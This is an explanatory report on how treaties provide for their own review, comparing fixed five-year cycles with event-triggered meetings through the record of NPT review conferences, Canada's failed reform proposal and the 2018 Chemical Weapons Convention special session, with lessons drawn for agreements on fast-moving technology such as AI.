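# Scheduled Review and Event-Triggered Review in Agreements on Fast-Moving Technology

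## How do treaties provide for their own review?

A review clause is a treaty provision under which the parties meet to examine how the treaty is working and what should change. This meeting is usually called a review conference, though some treaties call it a review meeting or a special session. Review clauses are common in arms control and also appear in nuclear safety and space law. In all these fields, governments write rules for current technology and then apply them, often for decades, as the technology changes. Review clauses follow two basic designs. Under a fixed cycle, the parties meet at set intervals, whatever has happened in between. Under an event-triggered design, they meet because something has happened or because enough parties have asked for a review. Drafters of agreements on artificial intelligence, which changes by the month, face the same choice.

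The 1922 Washington treaty, in which five naval powers agreed to limit their fleets, provided for both scheduled and event-triggered review. It defined the ships to be limited as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches. Nobody could know how long those figures would make sense, so Article XXI committed the United States to arrange a conference after eight years to consider what changes technical and scientific developments might require. The same article allowed any of the five powers to call a conference sooner if it believed that a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security.

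Without a review or amendment clause, a party to an outdated treaty has little legal recourse. Delcoigne, Rossi and Veenendaal, in *Arms-control treaties*, an article in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describe such clauses as a middle ground between two principles of treaty law. The first, *pacta sunt servanda*, holds states to what they have agreed. The second, *rebus sic stantibus*, excuses them when circumstances have changed fundamentally, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Gradual improvement in a technology seems unlikely to qualify. For arms control, the article traces the middle ground back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, whose signatories reserved the right to reach a new understanding whenever someone drew up a precise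 proposal in response to later improvements in weapons.

### Review, amendment and related terms

In a review, the parties examine how a treaty is operating without changing its text. Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 ban on germ weapons, is typical. As Sims quotes it in *The Functions of the BTWC Review Conferences*, the parties are to assure themselves that the convention's purposes and provisions "are being realized", and to take new science into account. In practice, delegates go through the treaty article by article and make decisions about future work. Bencini, van der Kwast and Zlauvinen wrote *Reflections on Review Conferences* (2023) after each had just presided over such a meeting. At the 2022 conference on biological weapons, one committee handled the article-by-article review and another handled future work. The delegates could not agree on the first part,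 so they dropped it and adopted only the second.

At review meetings under the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), the parties examine one another's actions more than the treaty itself. Governments drew up the convention after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl (IAEA, 2024). Each party submits a report on what it has done to meet its obligations, and the other parties discuss the report and ask for clarification.

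Amending a treaty's text is usually slow. Under the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, the depositary (the official who keeps the treaty's records) must circulate a proposed amendment at least 90 days before the meeting that considers it. The meeting can adopt the amendment by consensus. If there is no consensus, it can decide by a two-thirds vote to refer the proposal to a diplomatic conference, which must take place within a year and can adopt the amendment with two thirds of all the parties. Three quarters of the parties must then ratify the amendment. It takes effect 90 days later, and only for the states that have ratified it.

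A technical adjustment changes a treaty's thresholds, lists or methods through a simpler procedure than amendment. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990), or CFE Treaty, which capped the tanks, artillery and aircraft of the two Cold War alliances, allows this only narrowly. A Joint Consultative Group of all the parties can agree on improvements to the treaty, but any that go beyond minor administrative or technical changes must go through the amendment procedure.

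Expiry, or a sunset clause, means that a treaty or an obligation lapses on a set date unless the parties renew it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, with an initial term of 25 years, is the best-known arms-control treaty with such a term, but it is an imperfect example of expiry. Graham, writing as general counsel of the US arms control agency, read the clause as letting the parties choose between indefinite extension and extension for fixed periods. If they could not agree, the treaty would stay in force until they did. Withdrawal means that one party leaves while the others remain bound. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counts North Korea, which left in January 2003, as the only state to have withdrawn from the NPT.

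Review and amendment are less distinct than these definitions suggest. Delcoigne and colleagues note that the parties to the Antarctic Treaty have treated its review clause much like an amendment clause, and conclude that the difference is mainly one of degree. Most arms-control treaties since 1968 nevertheless keep the two in separate articles. Governments have a practical reason to want them separate, because once a text is open for amendment, any party can ask to change any part of it.

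### How a review conference decides

Most review conferences work by consensus, meaning that a text passes only if no party objects. This rule often comes from the rules of procedure rather than the treaty itself. According to the European Leadership Network's *Organisational matters relating to the postponed Tenth (2020) NPT Review Conference* (2021), NPT review conferences are not UN meetings, and the parties pay for them and have their own rules. In May 2026, the president of the latest NPT conference announced that consensus on an eight-page draft was not possible, as Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). By contrast, the states that have joined the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons ended their first review conference in early December with a joint declaration, according to the Nippon.com report *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference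 Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

Some treaties allow a vote. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the parties should decide matters of substance by consensus as far as possible. If they cannot, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and tries to bring the sides together. After that, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Delegations do not always use such a rule. Bencini and colleagues report that, before the 2023 review conference on chemical weapons, every delegation opposed voting on the outcome. The conference did vote on who should sit in its bureau, the group of officers that steers the meeting, but it ended without an agreed final document.

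The parties do much of the work of a review conference before it opens. They meet as a preparatory committee to settle practical matters such as dates, officers and the agenda, and sometimes to begin the negotiation. Preparations differ considerably between treaties. Bencini and colleagues list three committee sessions before the 20-day NPT conference of 2022, and one session in two parts before the 15-day conference on biological weapons. The 2023 chemical weapons conference lasted only five days, but a working group open to all the parties had met 22 times between September and April and given the chair a full draft.

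States can also use preparation to control the agenda, meaning which subjects a meeting takes up and which proposals it decides on. A related worry is politicization, in which states use a review to pursue or shield a party in a dispute rather than to examine the agreement. A meeting that opens two or four weeks after a request leaves little time for the usual preparation. The CFE Treaty partly addresses this by requiring a party that requests an extraordinary conference to give its reasons in the request, so that the others can prepare.

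### Four ways to convene a review

The simplest way to bring about a review is to put a date in the treaty. No party then has to argue for a meeting or takes it as an accusation. Scheduled reviews can still be delayed, as when the COVID-19 pandemic pushed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference from April 2020 to August 2022.

A second way to start a review is a request from a share of the parties. The number or share required, called the request threshold, can be anything from one party to a majority. Readers may not see from a percentage how much diplomacy this takes. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires one third of its 192 parties to support a request for a special session. That is 64 governments, the figure the OPCW (2018), the organisation that implements the convention, gave when it announced such a session. A majority would be 97. A paper on the draft text from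 the Italian institute IAI found that the convention's special-session clause broadly followed the practice of other treaties.

An agreement can also name qualifying events, which are occurrences that serve as grounds for convening a review. Under the CFE Treaty, once a party gives notice of withdrawal, the depositary must convene a conference within 21 days, even if no other party requests one. The same article names another event, a party's announcement that it intends to leave its group of states or join the other one, but in that case a party must request the meeting. Drafters therefore decide separately which events qualify and whether each one convenes a review automatically. Both kinds of trigger can produce false alarms, where a trigger fires without a material change, and missed events, where a material change fires no trigger.

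Technical events are harder to recognise than a notice of withdrawal, which is a dated document. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), known as the Moon Agreement, comes close to using a technical event as a trigger for review. Its parties undertake to set up a regime for mining the moon's resources when exploitation "is about to become feasible". But nobody is assigned to declare when that is, and the undertaking is carried out through the ordinary review clause, which depends on a date or a request.

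The last option is to leave the decision to a standing body that works between conferences. The Executive Council under *Article VIII* has 41 members and can request a special session of all 192 parties. It needs two thirds of its full membership (28 votes) for decisions of substance and a simple majority (21 votes) for procedural ones, so a fairly small group of governments can call the session. The convention also has a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts who follow developments in science and technology. The Board can advise the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, but Article VIII gives it no power to convene anyone.

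### What five treaties contain

The table sets out the review clauses in the texts of five treaties. The third column covers every way the parties can meet before the scheduled meeting.

| Treaty and clause | Interval | Who may call early | Time limit for convening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Art. XII (text in Sims) | One conference, five years after entry into force | A majority of the parties | None |
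| Chemical Weapons Convention, *Article VIII* | Within a year after the end of the fifth and tenth years in force, then every five years unless the parties decide otherwise | The Conference of the parties; the Executive Council; or one party with the support of one third | 30 days from receipt of the request, unless the request specifies otherwise |
| Moon Agreement, Art. 18 | None; after ten years the question of review goes on the UN General Assembly's provisional agenda | After five years in force, one third of the parties, if a majority concurs | None |
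| *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, Arts. 20–23 | First meeting within 30 months of entry into force, then at most three years apart | A majority vote at a meeting, or one party with the support of a majority | Six months, for the request route |
| CFE Treaty, Art. XXI | 46 months after entry into force, then every five years | One party, in exceptional circumstances; three parties, to consider an amendment; automatic on a notice of withdrawal | 15 days for exceptional circumstances; 21 days for the other two |

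All five treaties set a date for review and provide some way of meeting sooner. Three of them, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the CFE Treaty, are fully combined designs, with both a recurring review cycle and a way to convene earlier. Not every treaty provides for early review. In a mid-1980s survey of five arms-control treaties, Delcoigne and colleagues list no right to an early review in the NPT or the 1972 US-Soviet treaty on missile defences.

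The UN disarmament office's *Biological Weapons Convention* summarises Article XII as providing for a review every five years. The parties do hold reviews roughly that often, but the article contains no rule for any conference after the first. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the parties can meet early in a special session, which need not be a review but can take up any matter within the convention's scope. They also hold a regular session every year, so they can discuss a new technical problem without waiting for a special session or the five-yearly review.

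The last column gives the limit on convening time, which runs from a valid request or qualifying event to the opening of the meeting. Convening time is only part of the response lag, which runs from the change in the technology to the parties' decision on it, or to that decision's legal effect. Under the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, for example, the six months begin only when the request has reached all the parties and the secretariat has learned that a majority supports it, so they don't include the time it takes to gather that majority.

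The treaties that require fewer parties to call an early review also set shorter deadlines for holding it. A single party can have a CFE conference opened within 15 days, and one third of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can have a session held within 30. The nuclear safety convention requires a majority and allows six months. The two treaties with no deadline also require a majority, although under the Moon Agreement one third of the parties must make the request before a majority can approve it. Five treaties are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect if some drafters intended early review for regular use and others included it mainly as a reserve.

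Many treaties provide for both scheduled and event-triggered review, and their texts give a first indication of which matters more in practice. Under the CFE Treaty, an early conference is so easy to call that a government with an urgent concern has no reason to wait for the five-yearly one. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, on a strict reading, the majority's right to request an early conference covers only the first conference, held in 1980. Since then, reviews have followed a cycle that the parties created by later decisions.

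## What has the fixed five-year cycle produced?

The NPT is the usual example of a fixed cycle, yet its text requires only one review conference. Article VIII(3) called for a conference in Geneva five years after the treaty entered into force, and the parties met there in 1975. After that, a majority of the parties may obtain further conferences "at intervals of five years" by submitting a proposal to the depositary governments, which are the United States, Britain and Russia. The reviews could therefore have lapsed if no majority had asked for them. Nor can a majority use the clause to meet sooner than the five-year interval allows.

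The parties made the cycle standing practice in 1995 as part of a bargain over extending the treaty. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other parties give up nuclear weapons and keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy. When the treaty's first 25-year term ended, the states without nuclear weapons could have insisted on another fixed term, which would have given them leverage each time a term ended. They instead accepted an indefinite extension in return for a list of disarmament objectives, a "strengthened review process" and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Meyer (2017), in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, quotes the president of the 1995 conference, Jayantha Dhanapala, as convinced that the parties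 agreed to the extension without a vote only because of this package.

Under the decision on the review process, conferences should continue every five years. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, traces the current practice, with a preparatory committee meeting in each of the three years before a conference, to both Article VIII(3) and this decision. The five-year rule is therefore partly a political commitment, and the parties can change the interval without amending the treaty, as they did in 2022.

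### The record of eleven conferences

| Conference | Outcome | Dispute that blocked agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Final declaration by consensus | None |
| 1980 | No final declaration | The nuclear-weapon states' disarmament record, especially the lack of a nuclear test ban |
| 1985 | Final document by consensus | None; the text recorded differing views |
| 1990 | No final declaration | A comprehensive test ban |
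| 1995 | Indefinite extension and the accompanying package, without a vote; no agreed review of the past five years | The disarmament record |
| 2000 | Final document by consensus, with 13 "practical steps" on disarmament | None |
| 2005 | No substantive outcome | The agenda |
| 2010 | Consensus on a 64-point action plan | None on the plan; the review of the past five years went out as the president's own text |
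| 2015 | No substantive outcome | A proposed conference on a Middle East zone |
| 2022 (due in 2020) | No substantive outcome | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | No substantive outcome | Wording on Iran's nuclear programme |

*Will the NPT Review End Successfully?* (2026), by PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, counts six of the first ten review conferences as ending without a consensus document. The 2026 conference also ended without one, bringing the total to seven of eleven. This count only roughly measures the cycle's value, because it includes 1995, when the parties could not agree on a review but made the most important decision in the treaty's history.

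The disputes have changed. Those of 1980 and 1990 concerned disarmament and nuclear testing, which are central to the treaty. The three most recent failures came in a row, which had not happened before. In *Requiem for a Treaty* (2026), Meyer attributes them to regional disputes largely tangential to the treaty's core commitments.

### Who objected in 2015, 2022 and 2026

The 2015 dispute began in 2010, when the United States got a consensus document by making a deal with Egypt on steps towards a Middle East zone, including a regional conference by 2012. That conference never took place. In 2015 the parties considered a new proposal for one, and the United States blocked consensus over it, as Flatoff and Kimball report. The fixed cycle worked in one respect, since it brought the unmet commitment back before the parties on a known date, but the dispute over that commitment also kept them from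 adopting the rest of the document.

In 2022 only Russia objected. It had invaded Ukraine six months earlier and would not accept references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

The 2026 conference came closer to agreement than many had expected. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft early to leave more time for negotiation, and later cut the text from 13 pages to eight. The worst clash was over a paragraph stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the US delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused to accept it, and also objected that the final version no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, as an earlier one had.

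According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), Viet, the conference president, had two options on the last day. He could put the draft to the conference and make the objectors block it in public, or announce that there was no agreement and spare everyone the embarrassment. Viet did not put the 2026 draft forward, and no state formally blocked it, although the US representative blamed Iran in the closing session, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

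Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, describes all three conferences as deadlocked over a single regional issue and concludes that reviews should not focus on such issues. This seems right about the final objections, but it probably understates the problems in 2026. Late in the negotiations, Viet dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme and another on safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected. Those cuts upset Japan, South Korea and some European states. The five nuclear-weapon states had also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that something else might have made the conference fail if Iran had not. Elbahtimy found that, by the end, many of the treaty's traditional supporters were largely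 indifferent to whether the weakened draft passed.

### How the calendar slipped

The fixed cycle has not reliably produced a conference every five years. The pandemic delayed the tenth conference, which met more than seven years after the ninth. The parties then shortened the following cycle to four years by dropping the customary gap year between a review conference and the first preparatory meeting of the next cycle, as Viet explained in a plenary meeting that the United Nations (2026) transcribed.

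In *Behind the Scenes*, Potter (2023) partly blames the shorter cycle for the poor debate at the 2023 preparatory meeting, because the accelerated schedule gave delegates less time than usual to prepare.

In 2026 the parties had to choose whether to hold the next conference in 2030, which would have restored the original calendar, or in 2031. The Netherlands, speaking for 31 states, proposed 2030 with two preparatory meetings instead of three, the second as close to the conference as practicable but at least six months before it. The proposal lacked wide support, and Elbahtimy thought even basic consultations would have revealed this beforehand. The parties chose 2031, which will be 21 years after they last agreed on a substantive document.

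### What happened between conferences

North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest case of an event that did not fit the review schedule. North Korea gave notice in January 2003, almost three years after one review conference and more than two years before the next. Article X requires three months' notice of withdrawal. With one conference every 60 months, the chance that one will open within a given three-month period is about one in twenty.

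The parties could not call an early meeting and, as Meyer points out, they waited three years for the UN Security Council to adopt a resolution on the matter. They held a preparatory meeting in 2003, but delegates at such meetings usually take a few procedural decisions and leave everything of substance to the review conference. At the 2005 conference, delegates spent more than half of the working time arguing over the agenda and produced no substantive text.

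A review conference first responded to North Korea's withdrawal in an outcome document in 2010, more than seven years after the notice. Potter, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *The 2010 NPT Review Conference*, report strong language on the withdrawal and on the country's two nuclear tests, including the statement that North Korea "cannot have the status of a nuclear-weapons state". The parties spent a little over two of the seven years waiting for the next scheduled conference. They failed to agree there and waited another five years for the following one.

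Artificial intelligence in nuclear weapon systems is a different kind of failure, because a conference did come at a useful time. The first draft in 2026 referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and to measures against risks from emerging technologies, such as interference with communications and with command and control. Alice Saltini, an AI specialist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told PassBlue during the conference that agreement on human involvement was possible because the language was deliberately broad.

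The final draft contained neither reference. It kept some text on discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, according to the United Nations, but the conference did not adopt the document. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

There were signs of this a year earlier. After the 2025 preparatory meeting, Potter and Bidgood (2025) reported in *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* that few states from any region or political grouping were ready to acknowledge a need to discuss concrete proposals on AI and other disruptive technologies. An emergency meeting would probably not have helped, since governments already had a meeting where they could discuss these technologies and lacked the will to do so. The fixed cycle does make the omission more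 serious, because the next review conference is five years away.

### Canada's proposal for annual and emergency meetings

Canada worked for about a decade to fill the gap that North Korea's withdrawal had exposed. It argued that the NPT had an "institutional deficit". The NPT has no annual meetings with power to decide, no secretariat and no standing council, all of which later arms-control treaties usually have. In 2004 Canada proposed annual meetings, a standing bureau to provide continuity, and a way to convene extraordinary meetings when something threatened the treaty. *Permanence with Accountability*, a history of the reporting commitments made to the states without nuclear weapons, recounts that these ideas received little attention at the 2005 conference, which had little working time left. Canada then set up a contact group of about 30 states in Geneva.

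*Further strengthening the review process of the Treaty* (2010), from Canada and 16 other states, contains the fullest version. The co-sponsors included Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and Ukraine, so support was not limited to Western states. They proposed replacing the usual three preparatory meetings of ten working days each with three annual conferences of five days each and one preparatory meeting of seven days. The annual conferences could make substantive decisions, and the five-yearly review conference would remain.

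They also proposed an event trigger. If a situation threatened "the integrity or viability of the Treaty", one or more of the depositary governments would call an extraordinary meeting in New York, unless the next scheduled meeting was within three months. The depositaries would also have to call one if a majority of the parties, then about 96 governments, asked for it.

The paper's proposal would have suited a case like North Korea's reasonably well, since any one of the three depositary governments could have acted without collecting signatures. But all three are nuclear-weapon states. If one of them had caused the situation, calling a meeting would have depended on another depositary or on a majority. The proposal included no deadline for opening the meeting and no test for what counts as a threat to the treaty.

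Two further, more modest proposals were a "Chairs' Circle" of past, present and future chairs to pass on experience, and a support unit, at first a single official, to work full time on the treaty.

Potter and colleagues describe two sources of resistance. Some nuclear-weapon states worried about creating more UN bureaucracy. Some members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which has 116 states and is the largest grouping at NPT meetings, feared that the changes would undermine earlier conferences' decisions about the review process. Some states outside the movement shared this concern.

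The worry about bureaucracy seems inconsistent with the sponsors' figures. The sponsors estimated that a review cycle cost $8.7 million and took 50 meeting days, while their plan would have taken 37 to 42 days and saved $2.9 million to $3.5 million. Even three full-time officials, at about $2.6 million over five years, would have cost less than the projected savings. The concern about earlier decisions was better founded, since the plan would have replaced parts of what the parties agreed in 1995 and 2000. *Overcoming the NPT's "institutional deficit"*, a history of the Canadian initiative, gives a less charitable explanation, that the opposition came from quarters "less interested in having more effective tools of accountability". This was the reformers' view, and the stated objections neither confirm it nor rule it out.

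Very little survived. Disarming Conflict's *The NPT Review Conference II* (2010), a commentary written just after the conference, traces what happened to each idea:

- The parties rejected annual conferences, and the final document did not mention them.
- The Chairs' Circle became an encouragement to former chairs to be available for voluntary consultations.
- The support unit became a recommendation for one staff officer, and voluntary contributions would have to pay for the post.

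All of this appeared in the part of the document that reflected the president's views, not in the agreed action plan. The provision for extraordinary meetings also failed, and the treaty still has no mechanism for calling them.

### Further attempts at reform, 2022 to 2026

After the failure of 2022, the NPT parties agreed to set up a working group on improving the review process. It met in Vienna for a week in July 2023, and 101 states took part. According to its *Report of the working group on further strengthening the review process* (2023), the group considered two sets of recommendations from its Finnish chair, Jarmo Viinanen, and could not reach consensus on either.

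The official report does not name the objectors, and the meetings were private. Potter provides the most detailed account. Most delegations' main concern was making the nuclear-weapon states more accountable. The most popular proposal was a standard form on which those states would report their warheads, delivery systems and steps to reduce the role of nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States were willing to reserve time at future meetings to discuss the reports. Russia wanted each nuclear-weapon state to set its own limits on transparency, and argued that any reporting duty should apply to every party. China said that reporting does not achieve disarmament. Iran objected to any reference to inclusivity, and Egypt joined Russia in opposing the use of outside experts.

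On the final day a Filipino diplomat suggested a fallback: future meetings would set aside time for national reports, and the parties would keep discussing all the other proposals. Four states turned this into a joint text. Late that evening the Chinese delegation said it could accept the text if a reference to one conference document was removed, and Iran did not object. Russia insisted on substantial changes. Many heads of delegation had already gone home, and Viinanen stopped the negotiation.

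*Pragmatic Steps to reinforce the NPT* (Cronberg, Hajnozci and colleagues, 2023) attributes the failure to China, Russia and Iran together. Both this account and Potter's may be fair, since all three had resisted parts of the package during the week but, according to Potter, only Russia blocked the final compromise. At the preparatory meeting that followed, Iran went further and refused to let the factual summary by the chair, Viinanen, appear among the meeting's documents, even as a personal paper. The rules of procedure have allowed votes since 1975, so the parties could have outvoted Iran, but Viinanen was unwilling to break the tradition of consensus and withdrew the summary.

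Delegates tried again in 2025 and, according to Potter and Bidgood, made real progress toward agreement in a closed session on the last day of that year's preparatory meeting. The attempt then failed, largely because the Chinese delegation wanted allies that rely on a nuclear-weapon state's protection to report on those arrangements too.

By 2026 the reform had become quite small. Under earlier drafts of the outcome document, the nuclear-weapon states would have presented their national reports in interactive sessions every review cycle. The final draft limited this to the next cycle, removed the requirement for interactive discussion and moved the presentations to a "private plenary", which Elbahtimy thinks probably meant excluding civil society and international organisations.

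When the main document failed, the United States proposed adopting the document's seven paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported this. Russia rejected it, and China objected to picking one part out of a package. Chatham House lists Iran as a third opponent. The episode shows a difficulty in reforming a fixed cycle from within. The reforms concerned only how the parties conduct their reviews, but they needed the same consensus as everything else and came up for decision just after the main document had failed.

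### What the cycle has delivered

The agreements of 1995, 2000 and 2010 are the best argument for regular conferences. In 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent and set a deadline for negotiating a nuclear test ban. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time, in 1996, but it has still not entered into force. In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The 2010 action plan included 22 items on disarmament.

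The 2010 conference also shows how a scheduled meeting can recover from an earlier failure. After the 2005 conference collapsed, nobody had to gather a majority to call another, because one was already due. Governments could prepare for it, and the United States announced new disarmament measures in the months beforehand. Potter and colleagues describe how the conference president, Libran Cabactulan of the Philippines, brought together a small "Focus Group" of usually 16 to 24 parties to work on the hardest questions. On the evening before the last day, Cabactulan put forward a text and told delegates they could take it or leave it. Cabactulan also separated the contentious review of the past five years from the plan for the next five, so that delegations needed to agree only on the plan. The closing date put pressure on everyone to settle, though the same kind of pressure was not enough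 in 2026.

Regular meetings have also given governments an occasion to report on what they have done. In 2000 the parties called for regular reports on disarmament. According to *Permanence with Accountability*, 10 states submitted reports to the 2002 preparatory meeting, 28 in each of the next two years and 35 to the 2005 conference. The numbers fell to single digits at preparatory meetings before 2010, and the 2010 and 2015 conferences received 23 and 25 reports. These are small numbers for a treaty with about 190 parties. For the first decade, Russia and China were the only nuclear-weapon states that reported. All five reported in 2014, after the 2010 conference had told them to, but they did not adopt a common format that would have made their reports comparable. The cycle has produced much less accountability than the states without nuclear weapons thought they were getting in 1995.

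Review conferences also give non-aligned states a hearing that they lack elsewhere. The five nuclear-weapon states hold permanent seats on the Security Council and have great influence in the group of countries that controls nuclear exports. At a review conference, the non-aligned states are the largest bloc, and the nuclear-weapon states must at least answer them in public. In 2026 a large majority defeated US attempts to remove support for the test-ban treaty from the draft, but the conference did not adopt the draft.

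Even agreed texts have had limited influence on what governments do. During an argument about nuclear trade with India in 2010, the lead US negotiator on the subject said that the 1995 principles were a political obligation, not a legal one, and that the United States would not change its position whatever the conference decided. Most of the disarmament commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 remain unfulfilled. The successful and failed conferences therefore differ less in what governments did afterwards than the table suggests.

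### Is the schedule to blame?

The treaty's 1985 review is evidence against blaming the five-year interval for the deadlocks. It took place on the same schedule, when nuclear arsenals were close to their Cold War peak and Israel had recently bombed a reactor in Iraq. Chatham House points out that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless cooperated to reach consensus. Where delegates could not agree, they recorded that some states held one view and others another.

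A commentary from the European Leadership Network argues that more frequent meetings would have given the NPT parties more chances to respond. It compares the NPT with the UN General Assembly, which meets every year and responds better to immediate problems. But the NPT parties already meet in most years as a preparatory committee, and they have chosen not to use those meetings for decisions.

Two other disarmament meetings in late 2026 offer a comparison. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in January 2021, requires a review after five years and then every six years unless the parties agree otherwise. Its first review conference, in early December 2026, produced a package of decisions as well as the joint declaration. Parke's *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026) reports that more countries took part than in any previous meeting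 of the parties, and that 101 states have now signed or joined. Parke leads ICAN, the main campaign for the treaty, and so has an interest in presenting the conference favourably. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) gives a more mixed account, reporting that governments agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating an international trust fund to pay for it.

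A scheduled conference can therefore end in agreement even in a year as bad for nuclear diplomacy as 2026. This case is a weak test, however, because no state with nuclear weapons has joined the ban treaty, and its members already agreed on the question that most divides NPT members.

The decision on autonomous weapons is a better comparison. On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for such weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The date and place match the seventh review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, scheduled for 16 to 20 November, so the decision appears to have come just after the planned close. The convention restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties, which include the United States,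 Russia and China, review it about every five years and decide by consensus. Three of the states that clashed in New York in May could therefore agree on a next step for a fast-moving military technology six months later, under a similar schedule.

The agreement was modest. Experts have two years to draft the rules, and governments have not decided whether these will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The parties probably reached consensus partly because they left the hardest question open, which the NPT parties could not do with a sentence about Iran. The decision also took 13 years of discussion, including two earlier review conferences. The 2016 conference set up a formal group of experts, and the 2021 conference let the group continue without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

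## What happened when parties called a meeting because of an event?

Parties to four of the treaties compared earlier have met outside the regular cycle, prompted by a chemical attack, a nuclear accident, an expert study and a dispute over limits on armies. The table shows how long each stage took.

| Meeting | Event | Event to request | Request to opening | Opening to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
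| Chemical Weapons Convention, June 2018 | Attack on Douma, 7 April 2018 | 52 days | 28 days | 1 day |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, August 2012 | Fukushima accident, 11 March 2011 | At most 34 days | 16 months | 4 days |
| Biological Weapons Convention, September 1994 | Expert report, September 1993 | Under 7 months | At least 5 months | 11 days |
| CFE Treaty, June 2007 | A long dispute with no single date | Not measurable | About 2 weeks | No decision |

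### Chemical weapons, June 2018

The 2018 session grew out of a dispute about who could assign blame for chemical attacks in Syria. From 2015 to 2017, the UN and the OPCW ran a Joint Investigative Mechanism that assigned blame under a Security Council mandate. *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2018), the text of the June decision, lists the mechanism's main findings: Syrian armed forces were responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian state was responsible for the use of sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. According to *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018), Russia blocked an extension of the mandate in November 2017 and then vetoed several attempts to restart investigations. The OPCW still had a Fact-Finding Mission in Syria, but it could only establish whether an attack had taken place.

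Two attacks in the spring of 2018 made the gap more pressing. On 4 March someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. On 7 April an attack on the Syrian city of Douma killed 43 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. A French-led group of 34 countries met in Paris on 18 May and called for a special session. Eleven governments formally requested one in a letter of 29 May, and by 4 June more than the required 64 parties had supported the request.

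The decision came 81 days after Douma. It came more than seven months after the end of the joint mechanism, which is arguably the event that mattered.

The session opened on 26 June with 152 parties present. Its agenda had one substantive item, "Upholding the global ban against chemical weapons use", and even that went to a vote, which the supporters won by 98 to 9. Britain had submitted a revised draft decision four days earlier with 30 co-sponsors. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records five proposed amendments, from Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi, none of which got more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew a rival draft in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi withdrew after the main vote.

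The parties adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions by McLeish's count in *Chemical weapons*. Adoption required a two-thirds majority, which came to 71 votes. India, South Africa and the Philippines voted against the draft, so the opposition went beyond Syria's usual defenders.

The decision requires the OPCW's secretariat to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria when the Fact-Finding Mission has found use or likely use of chemical weapons and the joint mechanism did not reach a conclusion. Outside Syria, it allows any party investigating a possible attack on its own territory to ask the Director-General for experts to help identify the attackers.

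Russia, Iran and Syria objected on different grounds. Russia argued that attribution is part of taking coercive measures against states, which only the Security Council may do. That would have left attribution to a body where Russia has a veto, which it had just used. Iran made the more substantial objection, that the convention gave neither the Director-General nor the secretariat any right to attribute responsibility. The decision relies on general powers in Article VIII, under which the conference of the parties oversees the convention and reviews compliance, and opponents later argued that attribution needed an amendment. Syria called the decision "politicized" and alleged that its sponsors had used threats and intimidation. Malaysia, which had not voted against it, called it a "rushed job".

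The new powers have produced results, though slowly. The secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019 and issued its first report in April 2020, 21 months after the vote. It has issued four more since, the latest in January 2026. In four of the five reports, the team attributed attacks to the forces of the former president, Bashar al-Assad. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, counts six such incidents. In the other report, the team blamed Islamic State for an attack at Marea in 2015.

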